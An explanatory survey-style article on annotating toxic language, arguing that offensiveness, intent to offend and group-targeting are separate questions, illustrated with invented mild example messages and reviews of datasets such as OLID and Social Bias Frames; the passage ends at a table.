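# Offensiveness, intent to offend and group-targeting as separate labels in human annotation of toxic language

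## Three questions about one message, and why a single label mixes them

In toxic-language annotation, crowd workers, trained coders or subject experts read texts, usually social media posts or comments, and label them for rudeness, abuse or hatred. They follow an annotation scheme, which is a set of questions with definitions, answer options and a fixed order. Their labels are used to train a classifier, a program that learns from many labelled examples to predict the label of a text no annotator has seen. Researchers use its predictions to estimate how much abuse circulates on a site, and platforms use them to decide which posts to hide, delete or send to a human moderator.

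Platforms use classifiers partly because of the volume of content and partly because moderation harms the people who do it. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) note in their survey, *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, that moderators who read abuse all day report high rates of burnout, depression and post-traumatic stress. Most of the research they review treats detection as supervised classification, so the labels are the classifier's only standard of abuse. If annotators answered a muddled question, the classifier learns the same confusion.

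Annotators could be answering at least three questions. Offensiveness is how rude, disrespectful or upsetting a text is to a reader, whatever its author meant. Perceived intent is an annotator's judgement of whether the author meant to offend, which the annotator has to infer from a few lines of text. Group-targeting is whether a text attacks or demeans a social group, directly or through one of its members, and not only an individual. The target is often clear from the wording. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) collected all three as related but distinct judgements.

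### Eight kinds of message

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. The invented messages below cover all eight, though some of the answers are debatable.

| Offensive? | Intent to offend? | Group-targeting? | Message | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Pensioners are a useless lot, and I hope they all read this." | Open hostility to a group |
| Yes | Yes | No | "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse." | Personal insult |
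| Yes | No | Yes | "You fixed the router yourself? Amazing, for a woman!" | Unwitting stereotype, offered as praise |
| Yes | No | No | "Congratulations! When is the baby due?" | The colleague is not pregnant |
| No | Yes | Yes | "You southerners think of nothing but food and family." | A sneer that misfires: southerners happily agree |
| No | Yes | No | "You're the type who reads the manual first." | A personal insult that misfires: the recipient is flattered |
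| No | No | Yes | "With respect, I believe our club should not admit immigrants." | Polite argument for excluding a group |
| No | No | No | "You daft old goat, you've beaten me again!" | Banter between friends |

The polite argument is the hardest to place. Its tone is courteous and its author may sincerely hope to upset nobody, so an annotator who judges offensiveness by manners will label it not offensive. An immigrant who wanted to join the club may well label it offensive, which would move the message up to the same row as the remark about the router. Its group-targeting does not depend on the reader in this way, because the message proposes, however gently, to exclude people for being immigrants.

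Labels for banter are also unstable because an annotator usually sees the line alone. The two friends know what "daft old goat" means between them, but an annotator may reasonably mark it as a personal insult. The misfired sneers can be misread in the opposite direction. Without the surrounding conversation, little in "reads the manual first" suggests malice, and an annotator could easily mark it as a harmless observation.

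Now suppose the scheme has only one box, marked "toxic". Annotators who take this to mean offensive tick it for the first four rows. Those who take it to mean that the author intended to hurt someone tick it for the first, second, fifth and sixth. Those who take it to mean an attack on a group tick it for the first, third, fifth and seventh. All three readings lead to the same answer for only two of the eight messages, the attack on pensioners and the banter. Each reading also puts four quite different messages under the positive label. On the first reading, for example, the messages from Martin's tormentor and from the colleague with the congratulations are both marked toxic.

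Real posts are spread unevenly over the eight rows. Plain insults and plainly harmless remarks are probably far more common than flattering sneers, and a single label may work tolerably well for these common cases. In the other rows, two annotators who disagree about a toxicity label may agree entirely about the message, because one is reporting that it was hurtful and the other that no offence was intended.

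The field's terms have the same ambiguity. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the area, abusive language has a strong intentional component and offensive language is the broader category. Yet Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, count harmful language as abusive regardless of intent. Under their definition, a hateful reply to a hateful post is abuse even if its author wrote it to condemn that post. They acknowledge that an earlier taxonomy classed such replies as non-abusive counterspeech (speech that answers or condemns hate). Two datasets could therefore have different "abusive" labels for the same comment without any annotator making a mistake.

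Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a protected group, defined by a trait such as race, religion, sex or disability, though legal and platform definitions vary. A scheme that records hostility but not its target cannot distinguish hate speech from other hostile language. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes this difficulty in a corpus built to study hate against migrants and LGBTQ+ people. Many of the comments were aimed at other groups or at individuals, including other commenters, and labelling attitudes only as positive or negative could easily have misclassified them.

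When the labels are merged, a classifier has to learn a category whose members have little in common. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made this complaint about hate speech research in *Understanding Abuse*, because a single label often covered several types of abuse and models had to cope with the variation. They proposed sorting abuse by whether it addresses a specific individual or a generalized group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. The insult to Martin and the compliment about the router show why that might help. The insult contains an insulting noun and names its target, while the compliment is cheerful, has no rude words, and depends for its offensiveness on an assumption about women that the reader has to supply.

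### What speakers do and what their words bring about

Philosophy of language also supports asking separate questions. Since J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), philosophers have distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, which Austin called an illocution, from what saying it brings about, which he called a perlocution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with urging and persuading. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but cannot persuade them by saying "I persuade you", because persuasion depends on the effect on the listener.

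Offence, like persuasion, is an effect on the listener, and intent to offend is the aim of producing that effect. A speaker can try to offend and fail, as with the flattered reader of manuals, or offend without intending to, as with the congratulations. Group-targeting depends mostly on content rather than on effect or aim. Content here means whom the words refer to and what they state or imply about those people. The same content can serve a joke, a warning or a threat.

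Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, apply the distinction to text that language models generate. They separate types of system behaviour, such as stereotyping and demeaning, from real-world impacts, such as entrenching a social hierarchy. They define stereotyping as negative, neutral or positive, so the compliment about the router counts as stereotyping. Their definition of demeaning also covers utterances that disempower individuals because they belong to a group, so group-targeting cannot be defined simply as the use of a plural noun.

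Insulting is an awkward case for speech-act theory. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* excludes it from speech acts, along with convincing, because nobody insults a person merely by meaning that they are doing so. *On Insults* (Daly, 2018) defines an insult as an expression of a lack of due regard, which may be intended or unintended and may or may not cause offence. The two accounts differ over what an insult is, but in both, the wish to insult doesn't determine whether an insult has occurred. Daly's distinctions between intended and unintended insults, and between those that cause offence and those that don't, give four of the combinations in the table, and asking about the target doubles them to eight.

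Linguists who study impoliteness have argued for decades over whether it requires intent. Jonathan Culpeper collects their definitions in Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*. Many of them refer to "face", roughly the self-image a person wants others to respect. Some scholars require an intentional attack on it. Others, including Holmes and colleagues in 2008, count behaviour that the hearer finds threatening "whether intentionally or not". Marina Terkourafi uses "rudeness" for cases where the hearer recognises a face-threatening intention, and "impoliteness" for cases where the hearer is threatened but attributes no such intention to the speaker.

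Culpeper does not think full intent is necessary, and a case he reports in Lancaster University's *Intentionality* illustrates why. A friend who had not seen a woman for a long time told her she had more curves than before and asked if she had put on weight. She took it as "a huge insult" but added that he "wasn't malicious". On Culpeper's rating scales, she scored the remark very high for offence and low for intent. Her ratings could differ because she judged offence and intent separately. This is a single case, however, and she knew the speaker, which annotators almost never do.

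The same research suggests that the two answers are related. Studies of aggression and of hurtful messages have repeatedly found that people judge a remark as worse when they believe it was deliberate, so an annotator who thinks an author was malicious may also rate the message as more offensive. Culpeper also suggests that intention has several components, including wanting an effect and being able to foresee it. The friend may not have wanted to hurt her, but he could have foreseen that he would.

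Lancaster University's *Contexts* gives an example of banter. Culpeper arrived at a party just as it was ending, having mistaken 17.00 for seven o'clock, and the host called him a "silly bugger". He took no offence because the words so plainly clashed with their friendship. But he thinks context neutralises impolite language less often than one might suppose, because people tend to focus on the rude words and take offence with little thought for the circumstances. Annotators reading isolated posts have even less context to weigh against the words.

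### Measuring agreement between annotators

Whether annotators can keep the three questions apart is an empirical matter, and the usual evidence starts with inter-annotator agreement: how often they give the same label. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people ticking boxes at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, sets out the formula:

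$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each mark 100 posts as offensive or not. They both say yes to 30 and both say no to 50. Ana alone says yes to 10, and Ben alone to another 10. They agree on 80 posts, so $P_o$ is 0.80. Each says yes 40% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the posts and both say no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That makes $P_e$ 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

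Next they judge the same posts for group-targeting, which is rarer in this batch. Both say yes to 2 posts and no to 78, and each is again the only one to say yes to another 10. Raw agreement is still 80%, but each now says yes only 12% of the time, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to 0.05.

The low kappa is not enough to conclude that group-targeting is the harder concept. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that chance-corrected measures can be low when one label dominates, even if the raters mostly agree, and recommends reporting raw agreement as well. The low kappa still reflects real disagreement, since Ana and Ben agreed on only two of the 22 posts that either of them considered group-targeting. Kappa and raw agreement don't show how they would do on a batch with more such posts, so comparisons between questions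 also need the frequency of each label.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is more flexible, works with any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and can handle ordered answers (*Rating Roulette*, 2025). With ordered answers, a "yes" against a "maybe" can count as a smaller disagreement than a "yes" against a "no".

None of these agreement statistics measures whether a label is correct. Even if every annotator judges the router remark malicious, the man who wrote it may have meant well. Offensiveness poses a different problem, because two readers who disagree can both be reporting their own reactions correctly.

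### Scoring a classifier

After training a classifier on the labels, researchers test it on labelled posts they held back. Precision is the share of the posts it flags that carry the label, and recall is the share of the posts carrying the label that it flags. On a platform that deletes whatever the classifier flags, low precision means deleting acceptable posts and low recall means leaving up posts that break the rules. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

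In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, annotators mark 100 as offensive. A classifier flags 80 posts, including 60 of those 100. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, so F1 for the offensive class is about 0.67. F1 for the inoffensive class, which is much larger and easier to classify, is about 0.97.

Macro F1 is the plain average of each class's F1 score, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it, and here it is about 0.82. Every class counts equally however few posts it contains, which is why *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025) prefers it for unbalanced data. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of these 1,000 posts, an accuracy of 90%, but its macro F1 would be 0.47.

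Some researchers also use the name macro F1 for a score that averages precision and recall across classes first and then combines the averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. In the example above they barely differ, at 0.817 and 0.820, but anyone comparing scores from different papers should check which formula and which label each one used. A macro F1 of 0.82 for "toxic" measures how well a classifier reproduces the annotators' use of that word, and a classifier could get that score even if it always confused personal insults with attacks on groups.

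## How annotation schemes put the three questions

In some annotation schemes, the annotator picks one class from a short list. In others, the annotator answers several questions in turn, sometimes including a gating question, whose answer determines whether later questions appear. The scheme determines which of the eight kinds of message in the table above annotators can distinguish with their labels, however careful they are.

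### One class out of three

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to stop researchers from counting every rude tweet as hate speech. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful. Crowd workers put each tweet into one of three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers warned the workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful, and asked them to think about how the tweet's writer was using it. At least three workers read each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

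They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that its author means as derogatory, humiliating or insulting to the group's members. This definition includes two of the three questions, because the target has to be a group and hostile intent is one of two ways to qualify. The offensive class contains every rude message that doesn't meet the definition. The insult to Martin belongs there because it has no group target. The compliment about the router probably belongs there too, because its author neither hates women nor means to insult them. Since both messages get the label "offensive", nobody can tell from the label why either one failed to meet the definition of hate speech.

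Workers agreed much less often on the hate class than on the other two. A majority chose it for 5% of the tweets, but all the workers chose it for only 1.3%, so about a quarter of the hate labels were unanimous. The figures were 76% and 53% for the offensive class and 16.6% and 11.8% for the "neither" class, so about seven in ten labels were unanimous in each. The crowdsourcing company reported an overall agreement score of 92%, but three-quarters of the tweets were in the offensive class, so that score is a poor measure of agreement on hate speech.

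Davidson and colleagues also noticed that workers tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as merely offensive, even though the paper's definition of hate speech covers women as much as any other group. The workers may have read the three classes as degrees of severity and put sexism in the middle because they thought it milder. A worker who can choose only one class cannot record both that a message attacks a group and that the attack seems mild.

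The public file preserves some of the lost detail. It gives the number of workers who chose each class for each of its 24,783 tweets, according to *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026), which still uses the file. A tweet with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate speech" is labelled "offensive", but a researcher can still find the dissenting vote. The researcher can't tell from that vote whether the dissenter saw a group target, a hostile intention or just a nastier insult.

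### Merging the labels that workers confused

A longer list of labels does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) began by having crowd workers sort tweets into normal, spam and inappropriate. For an inappropriate tweet, workers could then tick any of five labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. After a trial on 300 tweets, the researchers took the 88 that workers had agreed were inappropriate and gave each to between 10 and 20 people. The workers disagreed about which label applied to most of the 88.

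Founta and colleagues counted the votes each label received on each tweet, then compared the labels in pairs to find out which overlapped, using Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and cosine similarity. Pearson's correlation is high when tweets that get more votes than average for one label also get more than average for the other. Spearman's does the same with ranks. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average, so it is also high for any two labels that workers use often. If two labels each got four, five or six votes at random on every tweet, their cosine similarity would be about 0.97 and their correlation about zero.

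| Pair of labels (88 tweets) | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Offensive and aggressive | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Abusive and hateful | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Offensive and hateful | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.54 |

The researchers merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label, "abusive". They dropped cyberbullying because workers hardly used it and because it involves repetition, which a single tweet cannot show. They kept "hateful" separate because it had no significant correlation with the other labels and because its definition specifies the groups under attack.

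The data support merging offensive with abusive more than adding aggressive to them. The Pearson correlation between offensive and abusive is a modest 0.32, which means votes for one label account for about a tenth of the variation in votes for the other. Aggressive has almost no Pearson correlation with either label in this round, although its rank correlations are statistically significant. By cosine similarity, abusive is closer to hateful, which the researchers kept separate, than to aggressive, which they merged.

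In a new trial with the four remaining labels (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), at least four of the five workers agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. Founta and colleagues acknowledge that the task had become simpler. Part of the gain also comes from the merger itself, because workers who would have split between "offensive" and "abusive" could now give the same label. The researchers then used the four labels for the full dataset of 80,000 tweets.

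Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, object that the merger leaves different phenomena "collapsed and confounded". Drawing on dictionaries and earlier research, they associate abusive language with the speaker's intention, and offensive language with its vocabulary and the recipient's reaction. On that view, the merged label mixes intent with offensiveness.

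The definitions that Founta and colleagues showed their workers strengthen the objection, in a way. They define offensive language as profane or rude language used "in order to insult" a person or group, and abusive language as rude or hurtful language with profanity that can debase someone or simply show intense emotion. The definition of "offensive" includes a purpose and the definition of "abusive" does not, which reverses the contrast that Caselli and colleagues draw. The two definitions also share much of their wording. The workers never answered separate, plain questions about the author's aim and a reader's reaction, so their confusion is good evidence that these five labels overlapped but weak evidence that people cannot separate intent from offensiveness.

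### Sorting by target

As a different remedy, Waseem and colleagues had proposed sorting abuse by its target and by how explicit it is, then choosing the labels. Intent is not one of their two dimensions, and explicitness cannot stand in for it because it concerns only the wording. A sarcastic compliment may be malicious but implicit, and an explicit insult such as "daft old goat" is harmless from a friend. Their "directed" category can also cover attacks on groups, since their examples of it include ethnic slurs aimed at a single user.

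They expected annotators to agree more easily about directed abuse because it has an identifiable victim. As support, they cited 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying, against kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The comparison is rough, since the 93% appears to be raw agreement. They recommended that annotators mark whether abuse is directed or generalized, so that researchers could model the two separately.

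*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 English tweets labelled under a three-level hierarchy. At level A, annotators decide whether a tweet is offensive, a category that includes open or veiled insults and threats as well as any profanity. At level B, they separate the offensive tweets into targeted insults or threats and general swearing. At level C, they label only the targeted tweets, recording whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation, an event or an issue.

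| Labels in OLID | Tweets | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 9,460 | 67.1% |
| Offensive, untargeted | 551 | 3.9% |
| Offensive, targeted at an individual | 2,507 | 17.8% |
| Offensive, targeted at a group | 1,152 | 8.2% |
| Offensive, targeted at something else | 430 | 3.0% |

OLID's group category extends beyond protected groups to people who share a political affiliation or any "other common characteristic", and half of the tweets came from searches for political terms such as "liberals" and "gun control". Zampieri and colleagues say that many of the attacks on groups fit the common understanding of hate speech. Many others may be partisan insults, so a researcher studying only hate speech has to sort the group tweets again.

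Two crowd workers labelled each tweet, and they agreed on all three levels for about 60% of the tweets. A third worker labelled the rest, and the majority decided. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for level A comes from an early trial with five annotators and 21 tweets, which is too few to establish how reliable the full dataset is.

OLID has no question about intent. Caselli and colleagues, who relabelled it for abuse, suggest that "targeted" can mean intended to offend or debase someone. The remark about the router is a counterexample, because it addresses a particular woman and demeans her although the speaker has no such intention.

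### Asking all three questions

Sap and colleagues asked annotators all three questions. Their Social Bias Inference Corpus, the dataset behind Social Bias Frames, contains 44,671 English posts, and three crowd workers from the United States or Canada labelled each one.

The offensiveness question is "Could this post be considered offensive, disrespectful, or toxic to anyone/someone?" Workers can choose "Yes, this could be offensive", "Maybe, I'm not sure" or "No, this is harmless", or say they don't understand the post.

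The next question is "Was the intent of this post to be offensive/disrespectful to anyone?" A hint below it gives the examples "offensive jokes, insults, personal attacks, profanity, aggression". The answers are "Yes, definitely", "Yes, probably", "No, probably not" and "No, definitely not". There is no "maybe", so an unsure worker has to lean towards yes or no.

After a question about sexual content, workers who marked the post as at least potentially offensive are asked, "Does the post imply offense/disrespect to an identity-related group of people?" They can answer that it could be offensive to a group, or that it is "just an insult to an individual" or to a group not defined by a shared identity. Those who choose the first answer then name the group, write down the stereotype the post implies, and guess whether the author belongs to the group.

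| Question | Positive answers | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Intent to offend | 43.4% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Group implications | 50.9% | 74% | 0.48 |

The 50.9% figure for group-targeting is probably a share of the answers to the group question, excluding workers who never saw it. Workers reach that question only through the offensiveness question, so group-targeting should not be more common than offensiveness across all the posts.

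The offensiveness and intent questions received positive answers at almost the same rate, and workers agreed about intent nearly as well as about offensiveness. This could mean that people infer intent quite reliably, but it could also be an effect of the hint under the intent question, which mentions insults and profanity. These are features of the text, so a worker who sees a swear word has grounds for answering "yes" without thinking about the author, which makes the intent question more like the offensiveness question.

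The choice of posts also brings the rates of offensiveness and intent closer together. About 31% of posts come from three Reddit forums devoted to dark, mean or offensive jokes, and about 27% from communities known for white supremacism or hostility to women. Offensive posts in such places are probably deliberate most of the time. Unwitting offence is more likely in a collection of microaggressions (small, often unintended slights against members of a group), which supplied 2,011 posts, under 5% of the corpus. One would expect near-equal rates from this mixture even if workers kept the two questions perfectly separate. Equal rates also don't show that the same posts received both labels.

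The next table shows the labels annotators would most likely give under each of the three schemes if they followed the definitions closely. It covers four of the earlier messages and a new one, a complaint about a printer.

| Message | Davidson and colleagues | OLID | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners are a useless lot, and I hope they all read this." | Hate speech | Offensive, targeted, group | Offensive, intended, group |
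| "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse." | Offensive | Offensive, targeted, individual | Offensive, intended, no group |
| "You fixed the router yourself? Amazing, for a woman!" | Offensive | Offensive, targeted, individual or group | Offensive, not intended, group |
| "The damn printer has jammed again." | Offensive | Offensive, untargeted | Not offensive, not intended, group question skipped |
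| "With respect, I believe our club should not admit immigrants." (if judged inoffensive) | Neither | Not offensive | Not offensive, not intended, group question skipped |

Published examples suggest that the two schemes label untargeted swearing differently. Zampieri and colleagues give the example of a tweet that uses a strong swear word to complain about a bad experience, which is labelled offensive and untargeted. Sap and colleagues give one that uses the same word to praise a music video, which is labelled not offensive. Pooling the "offensive" labels from both datasets would combine a rule about vocabulary with judgements about whether readers might be offended.

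### Turning several answers into one label

Most classifiers learn from one label per post, so researchers have to combine the annotators' answers. In their evaluation data, Sap and colleagues score "yes", "probably" and "maybe" as 1 and every other answer as 0. They average the scores for each post and count it as positive if the average is above 0.5. A post with the answers "yes", "maybe" and "no" averages 0.67, so it counts as offensive.

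*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses the same offensiveness answers but keeps them as a scale, with 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Some invented sets of answers show the effect this difference can have.

| Three answers | As 1s and 0s | Average | Label | Average on the 0–2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, maybe, no | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | Offensive | 1.00 |
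| Maybe, maybe, maybe | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | Offensive | 1.00 |
| Maybe, maybe, no | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | Offensive | 0.67 |
| Yes, no, no | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | Not offensive | 0.67 |

Under the binary rule, three unsure people produce the strongest possible positive, and two unsure people outvote one who is certain the post is harmless. The last two rows have the same average on the scale but opposite binary labels. The scale's average also fails to distinguish three unsure people from three who disagree completely, since it is 1.00 in both cases. The spread of the answers does distinguish them, so a study of disagreement needs the individual answers.

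The rule also counts any doubt about offensiveness as a yes, whereas doubt about intent counts as a yes if the worker chose "probably" and a no if the worker chose "probably not". In the full corpus, positive answers are slightly more common for offensiveness than for intent. But among the posts that Sap and colleagues set aside for tuning their models, after averaging, 42.2% are labelled offensive and 44.8% intended to offend. These differences are too small, and depend too much on the counting rule and the choice of posts, to show that unintended offence is rare.

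### What a gating question hides

A gate lets annotators skip the follow-up questions on harmless posts, so they get through more posts. It also makes little sense to ask for the target of an insult when there is no insult. But designers who use a gate are assuming that the skipped questions have no interesting answers.

The polite argument for keeping immigrants out of the club is a counterexample to that assumption. If an annotator judges it inoffensive, OLID and Social Bias Frames both leave the group-targeting label blank, as they would for a remark about the weather, so neither records that it targets a group.

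Suppose a dataset includes 200 attacks on groups, and 50 of these are so courteous that the annotators find them inoffensive. The gated labels will identify at most 150 attacks. If a researcher fills the blanks with "no", a classifier trains on 50 examples in which courteous exclusion is labeled as not attacking a group. If the researcher leaves out the posts with blanks, the classifier gets no courteous examples. Either way, its test score will be too high, because the test labels have the same gap.

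Social Bias Frames skips only the group question when workers find a post inoffensive, so they can still record an intent to offend. The sneer at southerners who happily agree with it can be labelled "not offensive" and "intended", but no label will show that it was about southerners. The scheme can therefore separate six of the eight kinds of message, while Davidson and colleagues' scheme has only three classes for all eight.

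A gate also complicates the averaging. If one worker finds a post offensive to a group and two find it harmless, those two never see the group question. Counting their missing answers as "no" gives a group-targeting average of 0.33, which makes the post negative, while dropping them gives an average of 1.00, which makes it positive based on one person's answer. In the tuning portion of Social Bias Frames, 66.6% of the posts with a group label are positive, far more than the 42.2% that are offensive, which is hard to explain unless missing answers are dropped.

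Each gate also leaves fewer posts to study. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026), one of the papers still using OLID, lists 860 test tweets for offensiveness, 240 for whether the offence has a target and 213 for the kind of target. Only 78 of the last 213 are attacks on groups. A classifier's recall for group attacks is therefore measured on those tweets alone, all of which annotators had already labelled offensive.

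How the order and layout of questions change the answers is a separate matter, and researchers have tested it by experiment.

### Schemes in use in 2026

Some annotation schemes still use a single label. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) describes a corpus in which every text is labelled either offensive or not, and its definition of offensive covers insulting, disrespectful, abusive and inappropriate content. Three native speakers relabelled an older collection by that definition, and the researchers balanced it to 3,802 texts in each class. The labels can support a filter for rude language in Urdu, but they don't record whom the rudeness was aimed at or whether it was deliberate.

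In many newer schemes, annotators first decide whether a text is hateful and then label the details. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers decide whether each of 10,000 Persian tweets was hateful. For hateful tweets, the annotators also labelled the kind of group attacked and whether the hostility and the target were explicit or implied. They did not label offensiveness or intent separately. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 for hate, 0.60 for the target category and 0.51 for implicit hate.

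*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) used a similar gate for 5,000 Arabic memes. Annotators marked a meme as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic, and agreement on this question was very high (kappa 0.91). They then labelled each hateful meme with one or more types of attack, such as mocking or dehumanization. Rude memes with no protected target went into the not-hateful class, where the finer labels were humour, sarcasm and "other". A cruel personal insult and a gentle joke about mothers can therefore both be labelled "not hateful" and "humour".

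The two definitions of hate also differ. *ParsHate* accepts occupations and political camps as targets, whereas *AHA-MEMES* requires a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. "Actors are parasites" could therefore be labelled hateful in *ParsHate* but not in *AHA-MEMES*.

These schemes often include intent in the definition of hate instead of asking annotators about it separately. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) gives the definitions used in several hate-speech datasets. One defines hate as intentional, though it notes that intent can be hard to infer, and requires a vulnerable or marginalized target. Another requires abuse of a protected group, or of a person for belonging to one, but does not require intent. Both datasets would use the label "hate", but annotators using the first definition might not apply it to an unwitting slur that annotators using the second would include.

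A few current schemes label intention separately. The 2026 edition of EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism online, used 8,294 memes and short videos in English and Spanish. The organisers define intention only for items already labelled sexist, according to *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams. The intention is "direct" if the author meant to produce or encourage sexism, and "judgemental" if the author described sexism to condemn it.

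This label separates counterspeech from the sexism it condemns. That is useful because the sexist class in EXIST also includes items that criticise sexist behaviour, and a moderator who deleted everything in that class would delete the criticism too. But "direct" and "judgemental" do not distinguish intended from unintended offence. The man who admired a woman's repair of the router was not condemning sexism, so an annotator would have to label his remark "direct", which would imply that he meant it to be sexist.

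Annotators found both EXIST questions difficult. For the 2025 memes, which had six annotators each, *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.282 for sexism and about 0.19 for intention. The rules for combining votes also affect which memes are evaluated. In the 2026 meme tasks, a meme needs more than three votes to count as sexist and more than two for a particular intention. If two annotators choose "direct", two choose "judgemental" and two say the meme is not sexist, it counts as sexist by four votes to two, but no intention has enough votes, so the organisers leave it out of the intention part of the standard evaluation. They run a second evaluation against the proportions of annotators who chose each label, which preserves the even split.

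Language models now do some of the labelling. For the Persian benchmark in *From Triage to Impact* (2026), two students independently checked machine-generated labels, including those for targeted group, tactic and severity. In *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework*, Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label most of their roughly 26,000 Chinese comments, and people labelled 2,607. Their scheme uses OLID's distinctions between targeted and untargeted attacks and between individuals and groups, and adds a label called "attack intent".

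The options for "attack intent" include racism, stereotypes, personal insults and mockery. Most of these are kinds of attack and don't show whether the author meant to offend. On a sample of 200 comments, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on this label with a kappa of 0.82, but that measures agreement on the kind of attack rather than on intent. The published counts are also inconsistent between labels. The first question has 12,382 comments marked "no attack" and the intent label has 17,331, so more than 4,900 comments must be attacks under the first question but not under the intent label.

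## Offensiveness: whose reaction the label records

Offensiveness is a reader's reaction, so an annotation scheme has to specify which reader. Annotators can report their own reaction, guess at other people's, or apply a written rule. Suppose a northerner is labelling the sneer "You southerners think of nothing but food and family." She may answer that it doesn't offend her, that it could offend somebody, and that it breaks a forum's rule against insulting regions. These answers are consistent, but in a dataset with a single "offensive" column, the first would be recorded as a no and either of the others as a yes.

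### "To you", "to anyone" and "against this rule"

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether each tweet seemed offensive or disrespectful "to you", and whether it could be considered so "to anyone". Workers could answer yes, maybe or no. Many of the tweets were in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. For the AAE tweets, workers given no further instructions answered yes to the "you" question 26.9% of the time and to the "anyone" question 42.5% of the time.

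Some gap is to be expected, because a person who takes offence counts as "anyone". The word also sets a low bar, since the annotator needs to imagine only one reader who would object, and an inventive annotator can do that for almost any post. The Social Bias Frames question, which asks about "anyone/someone", has the same weakness.

Kappa was higher for "anyone" (0.48) than for "you" (0.30), but raw agreement was nearly the same, at 76% and 74%. By the kappa formula, these figures imply chance agreement of about 54% for "anyone" and 63% for "you", so most of the difference in kappa comes from how often workers gave each answer. The higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that people are better at predicting offence than at agreeing in their own reactions.

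Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two aims an annotation scheme can have. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey, which is what a researcher studying public opinion needs. An engineer enforcing a platform's policy needs prescriptive annotation, which asks annotators to set their own views aside and apply the single view spelled out in the guidelines.

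Two annotators who disagree about whether a post offends them may have reacted differently, or one may have clicked the wrong button, and the labels alone can't show which. If they disagree about whether the post breaks a rule, either one of them has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so these were unusually hard cases.

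| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
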